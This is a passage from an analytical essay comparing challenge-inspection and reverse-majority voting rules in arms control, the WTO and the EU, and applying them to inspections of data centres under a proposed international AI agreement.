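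The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Its main objections were that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and business secrets, so the choice of filter doesn't explain the failure. Other governments also wanted a weaker text, which might have prevented agreement anyway. The compromise still suggests what negotiators thought governments would accept. The protocol had only a green-light filter for buildings that might contain biological weapons, although governments had accepted a red-light filter for any building that might contain chemical weapons nine years earlier.

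### North Korea and the IAEA's special inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, its staff can start the process by requesting a special inspection if the Agency's information is inadequate. The Agency needs the state's agreement for access to additional places. If the state refuses, the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors can decide by an ordinary majority that access is essential and urgent, and the state must then grant it.

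In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. The Board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

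On 1 April the Board voted by 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to report North Korea to the UN Security Council. No voting rule would have made much difference with a majority of that size. North Korea controlled the sites and never gave the inspectors the access they had asked for. In June it suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactors and put off the question of the waste sites for years.

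The refusal had some value as evidence because it turned a technical question about plutonium samples into an open breach that other governments could act on. But the IAEA has rarely used the power. Its only other well-known special inspection was in Romania in 1992, where a new government invited it to look into the previous regime's work. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria allowed one visit and then refused further access. The IAEA asked for cooperation for three years but never demanded a special inspection.

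### European inspections with quotas and no vote

Inspections became routine in Europe at the end of the Cold War. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. The Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement first adopted that year, requires governments to exchange information about their forces and military exercises. Under both, a government that wants to inspect another notifies it, and no council decides whether the request is proper.

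The CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document use quotas to protect states from harassment through inspections. The CFE Treaty based the number of inspections a state had to accept each year on how many military units and sites it had declared. Under the Vienna Document, a state does not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. It must answer a request within 24 hours, and inspectors can enter its territory within 36 hours of the request.

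Governments carried out several thousand inspections under the CFE Treaty. Under the Vienna Document, Russia had to accept only three inspections a year, and governments often hurried to claim one before other countries used them up. Opponents of quotas for challenge inspections had feared that quotas would make these inspections routine. Quotas did make inspections routine in Europe, and this was largely good, because no one is insulted by an inspection that every army receives several times a year, and officers on both sides get plenty of practice.

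These inspections were also much less intrusive than a search of a secret laboratory. They mostly involved counting equipment at declared bases or watching troops in the field. Hosts could keep sensitive places closed, and the CFE Treaty let them refuse challenge inspections outside declared bases.

Routine use of the quotas built up experience in good years, but it didn't secure access once Russia no longer wanted the system. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and stopped receiving inspectors under it. In January 2022, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine and other governments most wanted to inspect, it turned down a Latvian request to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing Covid-19. Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their own participation.

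### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a much stronger default in favor of proceeding than the OPCW. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, appointing a panel to hear a case and adopting its report both required consensus, so a government accused of breaking the rules could block either step by itself.

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed this in 1995. If two governments can't settle a dispute through talks, usually within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel. The members must establish it by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless they decide by consensus not to. They must also adopt the panel's report unless they reject it by consensus or one side appeals. A consensus to reject the report would have to include the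 government that won, so in practice nobody can stop a case by voting. In 1992, some delegations wanted the same rule for challenge inspections.

Current disputes show the rule's effect. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, which could have ended the matter under GATT but now only delays the panel until Brazil asks again. In February 2026 China got a panel this way, at its second request, on India's subsidies for batteries and electric vehicles, as LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports.

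Governments have used the procedure heavily. WITA (2026), a trade association in Washington, counts 631 requests for consultations, 376 panels and 297 panel reports between 1995 and the end of 2024. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states on every subject, opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025.

Great powers have been frequent targets of complaints. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) found 165 complaints against the United States up to September 2025, 98 against the European Union, 53 against China and 11 against Russia. Large, rich members also bring most of the complaints, because they have more trade at stake, more lawyers and more power to retaliate.

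Reverse consensus clearly changed what an accused government could block, but it is harder to say how many of the 631 disputes it caused. The 1995 reform also introduced deadlines and a right of appeal, and extended the rules to services and intellectual property, so disputes would probably have increased even without reverse consensus.

### One veto over the judges

The weak point was the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Its rulings are hard to block because reverse consensus applies to them too, but appointing its members requires ordinary consensus, so a single government can stop an appointment.

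The United States has for years blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a new appeal, and the last one's term ended in 2020. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States refused again. The United States complains that the judges invented obligations that governments never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

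An appeal also suspends the panel's report until the appeal is complete. Because there are no judges to hear appeals, the losing government can put off a ruling indefinitely by appealing. WITA counts 31 disputes since late 2020 that governments "appealed into the void". The United States did this in 2026 after a panel report on its clean energy tax credits.

Although the European Union wants the Appellate Body back, it too has appealed a ruling when there was no body to hear the appeal. In November 2025 it appealed a panel report on subsidies, and it told the other members that it would explain further "when an appeal instance becomes available", according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026).

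The EU and some other members, but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration instead.

New WTO complaints became much rarer. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counts 615 disputes up to the end of 2022, including eight in that year, so the average from 1995 to 2021 was about 22 a year. Combining its figures with WITA's gives 16 for 2023 and 2024 together. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 13 in 2025, the highest number in six years according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). The average from 2022 to 2025 was a little over nine a year. The loss of binding appeals is an obvious explanation, though governments have also turned to tariffs and security exceptions that they don't expect a panel to settle.

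The red-light rule still works as written when a government requests a WTO panel, but a losing government has regained much of the veto it had under GATT.

### The European Union's budget fines

EU governments have promised to keep their deficits below 3% of national income. In November 2003 the finance ministers declined to act against France and Germany for breaking the limit, because the European Commission (the EU's executive) couldn't win a qualified majority for its proposals. A qualified majority is now defined as 55% of the governments voting, representing 65% of their combined population.

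After the debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for certain penalties on countries that use the euro. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for failing to correct an excessive deficit takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments rejects it within ten days. Governments with a little over a third of the population can therefore keep a fine in place by not opposing it. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* (2014) attributes the laws that introduced the rule partly to the weak performance of the earlier budget rules.

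The first serious test began on 12 July 2016, when the finance ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. This started a 20-day period for the Commission to recommend a fine. The standard fine was 0.2% of national income, or about €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. The Commission could reduce or cancel the fine, and on 27 July it recommended fines of zero. The ministers let this stand in August.

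Newspapers reported that Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister and normally an advocate of strict budgets, had lobbied commissioners against fining Spain. Spain and Portugal had both been through a deep recession, and Spain had no stable government. A fine would also have increased the deficits it was meant to punish.

The red-light filter would very probably have let a real fine stand, since ministers could reject one only by a qualified majority. Ministers who wanted to punish Spain would also have needed a qualified majority to overturn the Commission's decision not to fine it. The EU did not fine any country for an excessive deficit in the rule's first decade. It did fine Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018 for misreporting their figures, but those much smaller fines, of about €19 million and €27 million, needed an ordinary vote of approval.

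### Shoes, electric cars and genetically modified maize

EU trade policy offers better evidence that a default can decide a result. In *Towards a new shape of the Union* (2013), Wim Van Aken and Lionel Artige compare the WTO and budget rules with an older rule for anti-dumping duties, which the EU charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices. From 2004 the Commission's proposals for such duties passed unless a simple majority of governments rejected them.

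In October 2006 the European Commission proposed duties on leather shoes from China and Vietnam. Nine governments voted in favour, 12 voted against and four abstained. Rejecting the proposal required 13 of the 25 votes, so the duties took effect even though more governments opposed than supported them. If approval had required a majority instead, the proposal would have fallen four votes short.

The EU later made such duties even harder to block by requiring a qualified majority to reject them. In October 2024, ten governments supported duties on Chinese electric cars, 12 abstained, and five, including Germany, opposed them. The Commission imposed the duties. If approval had required a qualified majority, the ten supporters would have fallen well short.

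Abstention has become common in EU votes on genetically modified crops. When there is no qualified majority for or against a crop, the result is "no opinion". If an appeal also fails to produce a majority, the Commission can approve the crop itself. A government that abstains can therefore let the approval go through while telling voters it didn't support the crop. In June 2026 governments gave no opinion at the appeal stage on a new maize and on renewals for other crops, and the Commission said it would proceed, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

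Members of the OPCW's Executive Council could find abstention just as convenient in a challenge inspection. But the EU votes concern markets, and abstaining on a challenge inspection could antagonise a neighbour with an army in a way that abstaining on a shoe tariff does not.

### Is the right to start more important than the vote?

| Procedure | Who can start it | Vote | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Any state party | Three-quarters to stop it | None known |
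| Test ban inspection | Any state party | 30 of 51 to approve it | Not in force |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA's staff | Majority of the Board, if the state refuses | Very rare |
| Vienna Document inspection | Any participating state | None | Routine until relations with Russia broke down |
| WTO panel | Any member with a complaint | Consensus to stop it | 376 panels by the end of 2024 |
| EU deficit fine | The Commission | Qualified majority to stop it | None in the first decade |
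| EU anti-dumping duty | The Commission, usually after an industry complains | Majority or qualified majority to stop it | Routine |

The budget fines and the IAEA's experience suggest that a procedure goes unused if the only body that can start it has reasons not to. The Commission works with Spain's government every day, and the IAEA depends on states for access and money. A right that every member holds should therefore be used more often, as it has been at the WTO.

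Challenge inspections, which every state party can request, contradict this, and so does the European Commission's behaviour. The Commission has the sole right to propose both deficit fines and anti-dumping duties, with a similar default in each case, and it regularly proposes duties. Evidently it matters who has to pay, because duties target foreign producers, such as Chinese shoemakers, who have no commissioner in Brussels, while fines fall on member states, which each have one.

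What a government stands to gain from starting a case better explains whether it does so. Comerma's summary of earlier research describes WTO disputes as selective, with governments filing when a well-organised industry is losing money and the expected return justifies the legal costs. A complaining country that wins keeps much of the benefit, unlike a government that exposes a chemical weapons plant.

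Governments also view a request to start the procedure differently in each body. Under WTO rules, using the dispute procedure should not be considered "contentious", and after hundreds of cases, governments mostly treat it that way. Close allies bring cases against each other over steel and aircraft. Frequent use had also made Vienna Document inspections routine. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so the first would have no such precedent.

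The voting rule seems to matter once a procedure has started. It decided the outcome on the shoe duties in 2006 and stops the United States from blocking Brazil's panel in 2026. Its influence on whether anyone starts a procedure is much harder to measure, because a government that expects to lose a vote usually never makes the request. The seven procedures also differ in almost every other way, so comparing them cannot cleanly separate the effect of the voting rule from other causes.

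### Where opponents go when they can't win the vote

The WTO is the clearest case of opponents shifting their resistance to another stage of the process. The United States could not get rulings it considered illegitimate rejected, because the winning side would never agree, so it vetoed the appointment of appeals judges instead. However, the reverse consensus rule had worked for more than two decades before appeals stopped, and American officials objected to the content of the rulings at least as much as to their adoption by default. The default made that grievance harder to resolve because even a large majority could not reject a badly reasoned ruling.

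In 2016 opponents of a fine for Spain went to the European Commission before it made a recommendation. Afterwards, they would have needed a qualified majority to block it. Van Aken and Artige ask whether rules of this kind make it easier to act but make decisions less legitimate, since a minority can carry them. The Spanish case suggests that the Commission shared this concern and was reluctant to use a power that so few governments openly supported.

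North Korea's case complicates the pattern. The IAEA's Board could act by an ordinary majority, so its vote was not especially hard to block, but North Korea still refused inspectors entry and then threatened to leave the treaty. Russia refused Latvian inspectors under an agreement that involved no vote. Governments resist inspections wherever they have control, so making a vote hard to block removes only one of their opportunities.

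EU states that fail to stop a trade duty in the vote cannot block it later. Germany opposed the duties on Chinese electric cars but had to collect them, because EU law binds its customs officers. A state that failed to stop a challenge inspection on its territory would be in a much stronger position, because its own officials would still control the airport and the gates of the site.

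## What a short-notice inspection could establish at an AI site

Inspectors who reached a suspected AI site within a day or two could probably tell whether it held a large number of AI chips. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips had been doing, because the operator could delete the relevant software and records in minutes. A short-notice inspection would therefore reveal much less about past violations at an AI site than at a chemical plant, unless equipment had been recording the chips' activity beforehand.

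### Inspection clauses in proposed AI agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and the limit for a run would be 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

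Scher and colleagues modelled the draft agreement's challenge-inspection clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request an inspection if it had credible information about a suspected site, and the agreement's own analysts could also prompt one. The United States and China would both have to approve the inspection. The accused state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after the team lands. No member would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

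During those 24 hours, foreign officials could watch the site and search any people and vehicles that left. OPCW inspectors may not search people or private cars. The wider power makes sense for AI, because somebody could carry the most important evidence out in a pocket. But the officials could not start searching until they reached the site. The draft suggests putting declared chips within 12 hours' reach of an international airport, and a secret site could be much more remote.

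The clause requires both the accused state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors, using lists prepared in advance, but it doesn't specify what happens if the accused state rejects everyone available. It also doesn't specify how long an inspection may last or what inspectors may open, copy or test. It only requires them to protect sensitive information and report what is relevant to the agreement.

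Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026) studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and proposed an AI organisation modelled partly on the OPCW. The organisation would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They argue that governments don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. That explanation is too narrow for the Chemical Weapons Convention, because states without such patrons aren't known to have faced requests either.

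An automatic trigger would still remove an obstacle, since governments are reluctant to make accusations. But governments would have to argue earlier, over which readings count as unusual, a question Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, to inspect only the largest clusters of chips. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. This would protect trade secrets well, but it wouldn't find hidden sites.

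### A data centre compared with a chemical plant

Inspectors at a suspected chemical weapons plant can look for traces of the banned substance, which may survive cleaning. An AI chip keeps no comparable trace of its past calculations. The same chips can train a medical model one week and a banned model the next, and they lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw a stronger contrast, pointing out that sarin has no civilian use. The comparison is a little unfair, since chlorine has many civilian uses, but chemical inspectors at least have a substance to test.

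A data centre is, however, much easier to recognise than a chemical weapons plant. Scher and colleagues note that the server racks and cooling equipment make its purpose obvious to anyone inside. A large one is also hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling, and satellites can photograph the substation and power lines. The draft suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, to check that none has become a secret data centre.

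Inspectors can use electricity consumption to work out where to look, but they can learn very little from it about what the chips are computing. Even detailed power readings from inside a data centre don't reliably show what kind of work is going on, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

The table gives rough estimates of how long each type of evidence would last if the host wanted to get rid of it.

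| Evidence | How quickly it could disappear | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, substations and cooling equipment | Months or years | That the site could run a large number of chips |
| Chips and servers | Hours for a small cluster, weeks for a very large one | How much computing power the site has |
| Purchase and shipping records | Slowly, because suppliers keep copies | Who bought the chips, and roughly how many |
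| Staff's memories | Slowly, though a state can silence witnesses | What the project was for |
| Logs and training software | Minutes | What the chips had been doing |
| Model weights | Minutes | What somebody had trained |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A model with 500 billion weights, each taking up one byte, is 500 gigabytes. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in under seven minutes.

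Purchase records last longer because the manufacturer and distributor hold copies that the host can't reach, but they may not show where smuggled chips ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

### What a site could do in 108 hours

Scher and colleagues also calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table combines their results with an estimate of how much equipment the host would have to move to hide each cluster, assuming a server holds eight chips and weighs 130 kg.

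| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Servers to move | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12,500 | 1,600 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1,250 | 160 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 125 | 16 tonnes |
| 100 | 4 months | 13 | 1.7 tonnes |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 | 0.3 tonnes |

Small clusters are easy to move but slow. A single lorry could take away 100 chips, but a cluster that size would need four months to complete a banned run, which gives investigators time to hear about it. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish the same run in an afternoon, but the host could not remove 1,600 tonnes of servers unnoticed before inspectors arrived. The hardest size for inspectors to catch may be around 1,000 chips, which could finish the run in 12 days and fit on one or two lorries overnight.

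On the same figures, about 2,600 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 108 hours, and about 11,700 could do it in 24 hours. Even with the draft's shorter deadline, the operator of a large data centre could start and finish a banned run after hearing that inspectors were coming.

Companies have already trained dozens of models above that limit, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A run a hundred times larger would take 100,000 chips nearly 12 days. Inspectors who got in within one day, or even five, could interrupt it if somebody had noticed it early enough. They might instead find idle chips and empty disks.

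An AI inspection agency could shorten the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable by watching the exits from the moment of notice, rather than starting up to 36 hours after the team lands, and by dropping the 72 hours of negotiation over the perimeter. It would also have to monitor or cut the site's data connections, since guards at the exits can't see files being sent over a network. But even a one-hour deadline would leave time to delete the logs, so the agency would need equipment installed at the site beforehand to learn what the chips had done.

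Scher and colleagues rely on such equipment at declared sites. They list tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared computations to check the declarations. Inspectors could also be present continuously. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. They could weigh the larger vehicles that left and X-ray some of them, but couldn't go inside the factory. Inspectors watching a data centre this way would catch chips leaving the site, but they would miss models being transferred out.

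Permanent equipment could also preserve some evidence of computations after the host had deleted the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes hardware that produces cryptographic commitments while the chips are working. A commitment is a short code that identifies a set of data without revealing it. If the owner later gave the inspectors different data, the codes wouldn't match. The owner could still delete the data, but the agency would know it had existed and could treat the failure to produce it as a breach.

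### Managed access for models and trade secrets

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that governments may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. Under managed access, the host of a challenge inspection can log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still see the reactors, but logging off the computers at a data centre would hide nearly everything except the number of chips.

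Managed access should work well if the dispute is about the number of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification describes inspectors visiting sites to count chips, examine them for tampering and audit security. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any model or data to do the count, so the host could turn off every screen and still let them read serial numbers and compare the total with its declaration.

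Random selection also works better for identical racks than for the fifteen laboratory rooms in the 2002 workshop scenario. If somebody had tampered with the monitoring devices in 100 of 1,000 racks, inspectors who picked 30 racks at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one tampered rack. They would have to choose from every rack in the building, though, so the method would fail if racks were hidden in a concealed room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspecting data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

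Secrets are harder to protect when the dispute is about what the chips computed, because the evidence is the training software and the weights, which may be a company's most valuable secrets. Harack proposes that software examine them instead of people. Inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can check a test program in advance to make sure it reports only the agreed result.

The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this on private data from more than one organisation. One technology that makes it possible is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data secret while a program uses it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, the two countries an AI agreement would most need to check.

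At an undeclared site, the host could give the test program a harmless model and keep the banned one somewhere else. Cryptographic commitments would reveal the substitution only if the site had already been producing them, and a secret project would have no reason to install the hardware to do so. Software tests therefore work best at sites that have already accepted monitoring, which are the sites a violator is least likely to use.

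Military sites would probably get extra protection from inspection. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter to national security. Some such concession may be unavoidable, because Harack, Trager and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are. But limiting inspectors' access would also give a government a good reason to put a banned project on a military base.

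For declared sites, the MIRI draft has a fallback that reveals no secrets. If the agency can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would stop a violation in progress, but inspectors would learn nothing about what the chips had done before the shutdown.

### Do inspections add anything to continuous monitoring?

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, give inspections of hidden sites a minor role. They describe six main ways to verify an agreement on large-scale AI: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually work on its own. They list inspections for undeclared clusters separately, among 15 supplementary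 methods that are too limited in scope or too easy to evade. A violator could put a data centre underwater, disguise it as another kind of building, or spread the training over many small sites.

Continuous monitoring can also record a site all year, while inspectors see it for a few days. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspected each other directly. They recommend monitoring as the main method for AI, with inspections as a backstop. That history is only partly relevant to hidden sites, though, because the IAEA's cameras are in places that governments have declared.

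The best argument for inspections is that nobody can attach a sensor to a chip without knowing where it is. Chips that stopped working without a licence from the agency could solve this problem, because they would be useless at a secret site. Existing chips have no such lock, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might need replacing. Scher and colleagues expect that developing chip features that could resist a capable government will take two to five years, plus more time to install them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, until then, physical access can often substitute for these features.

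The agency can use sales records to narrow its search, but not to finish it. Suppose manufacturers have sold a million H100s and the agency can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours if somebody had gathered them in one place. They might equally be broken or scattered among small owners, and the agency couldn't tell which from the total. It would need a lead to a particular building, such as unusual power use, a shipment that never arrived, or a tip from an electrician. An inspection is a good way to settle a lead like that, because inspectors can see whether the building is full of servers.

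A clean result would therefore mean more than it often does at a chemical site, at least if the question was whether a large cluster existed. Inspectors who walked through every room of a warehouse within 24 hours and found no servers could be fairly confident that it hadn't held 10,000 chips the day before, especially if nobody had seen a convoy leave. But if they found a working data centre with nothing suspicious on its disks, they would learn very little about what it had trained.

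Counting servers and judging software also require different staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. An agency could train technicians to count chips, but it would struggle to hire people who could recognise a banned training method in unfamiliar code, and it would have to keep updating their instructions as the technology changed.

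An agreement can treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself, and Baker and colleagues note that others could presume the state was hiding a more serious one. A government would struggle to explain why inspectors can't enter a warehouse that uses as much electricity as several thousand homes. It could more easily explain a refusal at a military data centre, where an honest government might also keep inspectors out.

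## What a reverse-majority vote would offer an AI agency

A red-light filter would let an AI agency send inspectors quickly, without the consent of any single powerful state. It would be a poor rule for most halt orders, because a state with a few loyal allies could use it to shut down a rival's AI projects. It also wouldn't make a reluctant government request an inspection.

No such agency exists, so its voting rules are still undecided. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but wants institutions that can set safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the chemical and nuclear treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with technical inspections.

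### The case for a red-light filter

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues uses a green-light filter, under which an inspection needs the approval of both the United States and China, the council's only initial members. An accused state can take part in the decision, so each of the two could veto an inspection of its own sites or an ally's. Scher and colleagues argue that the council should reflect where power over AI lies, and that a small group can change the rules faster.

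*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI rules should prevent a problem seen in nuclear arms control, where states with a veto in the UN Security Council can protect themselves and their friends from referral and sanctions. A red-light filter would prevent this for inspections, since no single state could stop an inspection.

Speed matters more for AI than for most chemical weapons work, because 10,000 H100 chips could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. The draft also lets a state sabotage or bomb a suspected AI project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for the agency if it decides within hours or days. A government has more reason to act alone if it expects the council to argue for weeks.

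The red-light filter is only part of the reason the process is fast. An agency could book flights while the council deliberates under either filter, and either vote could have a twelve-hour deadline. The main difference is that delay helps the accused state under a green-light filter, whereas it helps the inspectors under a red-light one.

This advantage is an inference from the voting rules, since no AI agency has tried them. It would probably be greatest in a council full of middle-sized states that buy chips from one AI power and sell goods to the other. These states could let an inspection go ahead without publicly supporting it.

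### A council of twenty

Suppose an AI agency has a council of 20 states, and stopping an inspection takes 15 votes. State A, a leading AI power, has five close allies on the council, and its rival, state B, has four. The other nine members are unaligned. The requesting and inspected states can't vote but still count towards the 20.

If A asks to inspect B, the other 18 members can vote. B's four allies and the nine unaligned states have 13 votes, but they need 15 to stop the inspection. A's allies can therefore ensure the inspection goes ahead by abstaining, even if one of them votes to stop it.

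| Requesting state | Inspected state | Most votes to stop it if the requesting state's allies abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 13 | Goes ahead |
| B | A | 14 | Goes ahead |
| A | An unaligned member | 13 | Goes ahead |
| An unaligned member | A | 13, if B's bloc abstains | Goes ahead |
| An unaligned member | A | 18, if B's bloc opposes it too | Depends on the other unaligned states |

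Excluding the two parties from the vote decides the outcome when B asks to inspect A. A's allies and the unaligned states have 14 of the 15 votes needed to stop the inspection, and A would supply the last one if it could vote. The agreement would also have to be clearer than the Chemical Weapons Convention about whether the excluded states count towards the total. If they didn't, a three-quarters majority of the remaining 18 states would require only 14 votes, so A's allies and the unaligned states could stop the inspection without A.

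The last row of the table shows what happens if the two AI powers vote together, perhaps because neither wants small countries asking about its data centres. With A excluded, the two blocs have ten votes and need five more from the other eight unaligned states, so any four of those states can save the inspection by abstaining. If A could vote, five would have to abstain.

Under a reverse-majority vote, two rival powers and all their allies couldn't block an inspection without other members' votes, whereas in the Scher draft either power could block one alone. Excluding the requesting and inspected states from the vote wouldn't work in that draft's original council, because nobody would be left to vote on an American request to inspect China.

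A leading AI state would probably want a permanent seat, especially after Russia lost its place on the OPCW's Executive Council in the 2023 election that FDD describes. Under the red-light filter, granting a permanent seat would concede little, because the member would have only one of the 15 votes needed to stop an inspection elsewhere and no vote on an inspection of its own territory.

### Harassment and exposed secrets

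The vote would do little to stop harassment, because the voting rule protects A's requests whether or not they are honest. A could send inspectors to B every month on flimsy grounds as long as four of its five allies abstained.

A yearly limit works better because nobody has to judge A's motives. The Scher draft's limit of 20 inspections per state is rather high for this purpose. If each inspection lasted 84 hours, the longest a chemical inspection can last without the host's consent, inspectors could be at B's sites for 70 days a year. A lower limit for each requesting state would still let several countries act on separate suspicions.

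Some of the harm from a malicious request comes from publicity rather than from the inspection itself. Open Nuclear Network (2024), drawing on cases from the chemical and biological weapons treaties, warns that formal questions about compliance create "a very public stage" that states could misuse, and thinks governments build confidence more easily in private.

An AI agreement could allow both methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention preserves the right of any two or more members to arrange inspections by mutual consent. A and B could use such a right to settle a doubt quietly, but the other members might learn nothing from the inspection. The reported American visit to Sudan had this weakness.

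Trade secrets are at little risk when inspectors only count chips, but at much greater risk when inspectors examine what the chips computed. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly to protect trade secrets, and the same concern could be enough to keep a major power out of an AI agreement.

A sensible compromise would be to use short-notice inspections mainly to look for hidden chips and tampered equipment, and to use monitoring devices installed beforehand to check computation. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about an international AI plan from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, points out that outsiders have little view of the training inside data centres. Inspectors arriving at short notice often couldn't reconstruct that training anyway, so the compromise gives up less than it seems to. But it would leave computation at undeclared sites unmonitored, because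 nobody has installed devices there.

### Would the leading AI states join?

The state with the most advanced AI has the most to lose from a council it can't control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers having AI chips themselves enforce international rules. If a major state couldn't block new rules, other states might collude to slow a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, either over a political quarrel or to force it to share its technology. The paper therefore expects major states to seek an effective veto, but adds that being able to overrule one of them could help keep power from becoming too concentrated.

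That fear is about decisions that change what a state can do with its chips. An inspection leaves the chips running, so a state could accept a red-light filter for inspections while insisting on a veto over new rules. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted chemical inspections that they have no legal right to veto. This is encouraging, but none of their economies depended on chemical weapons, and they may value their lead in AI much more than they valued those weapons.

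Scher and colleagues would also put states that stay out at a disadvantage. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. These terms could persuade a country that imports its chips, but they would have much less influence on the United States and China, because the agreement needs both to enforce the terms.

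Governments could instead start with less intrusive arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes leaving trial inspections of data centres until the fifth phase of its plan. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't have its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. A gradual start would make it easier for governments to join, but thirteen years would be a very long delay given how fast AI is developing.

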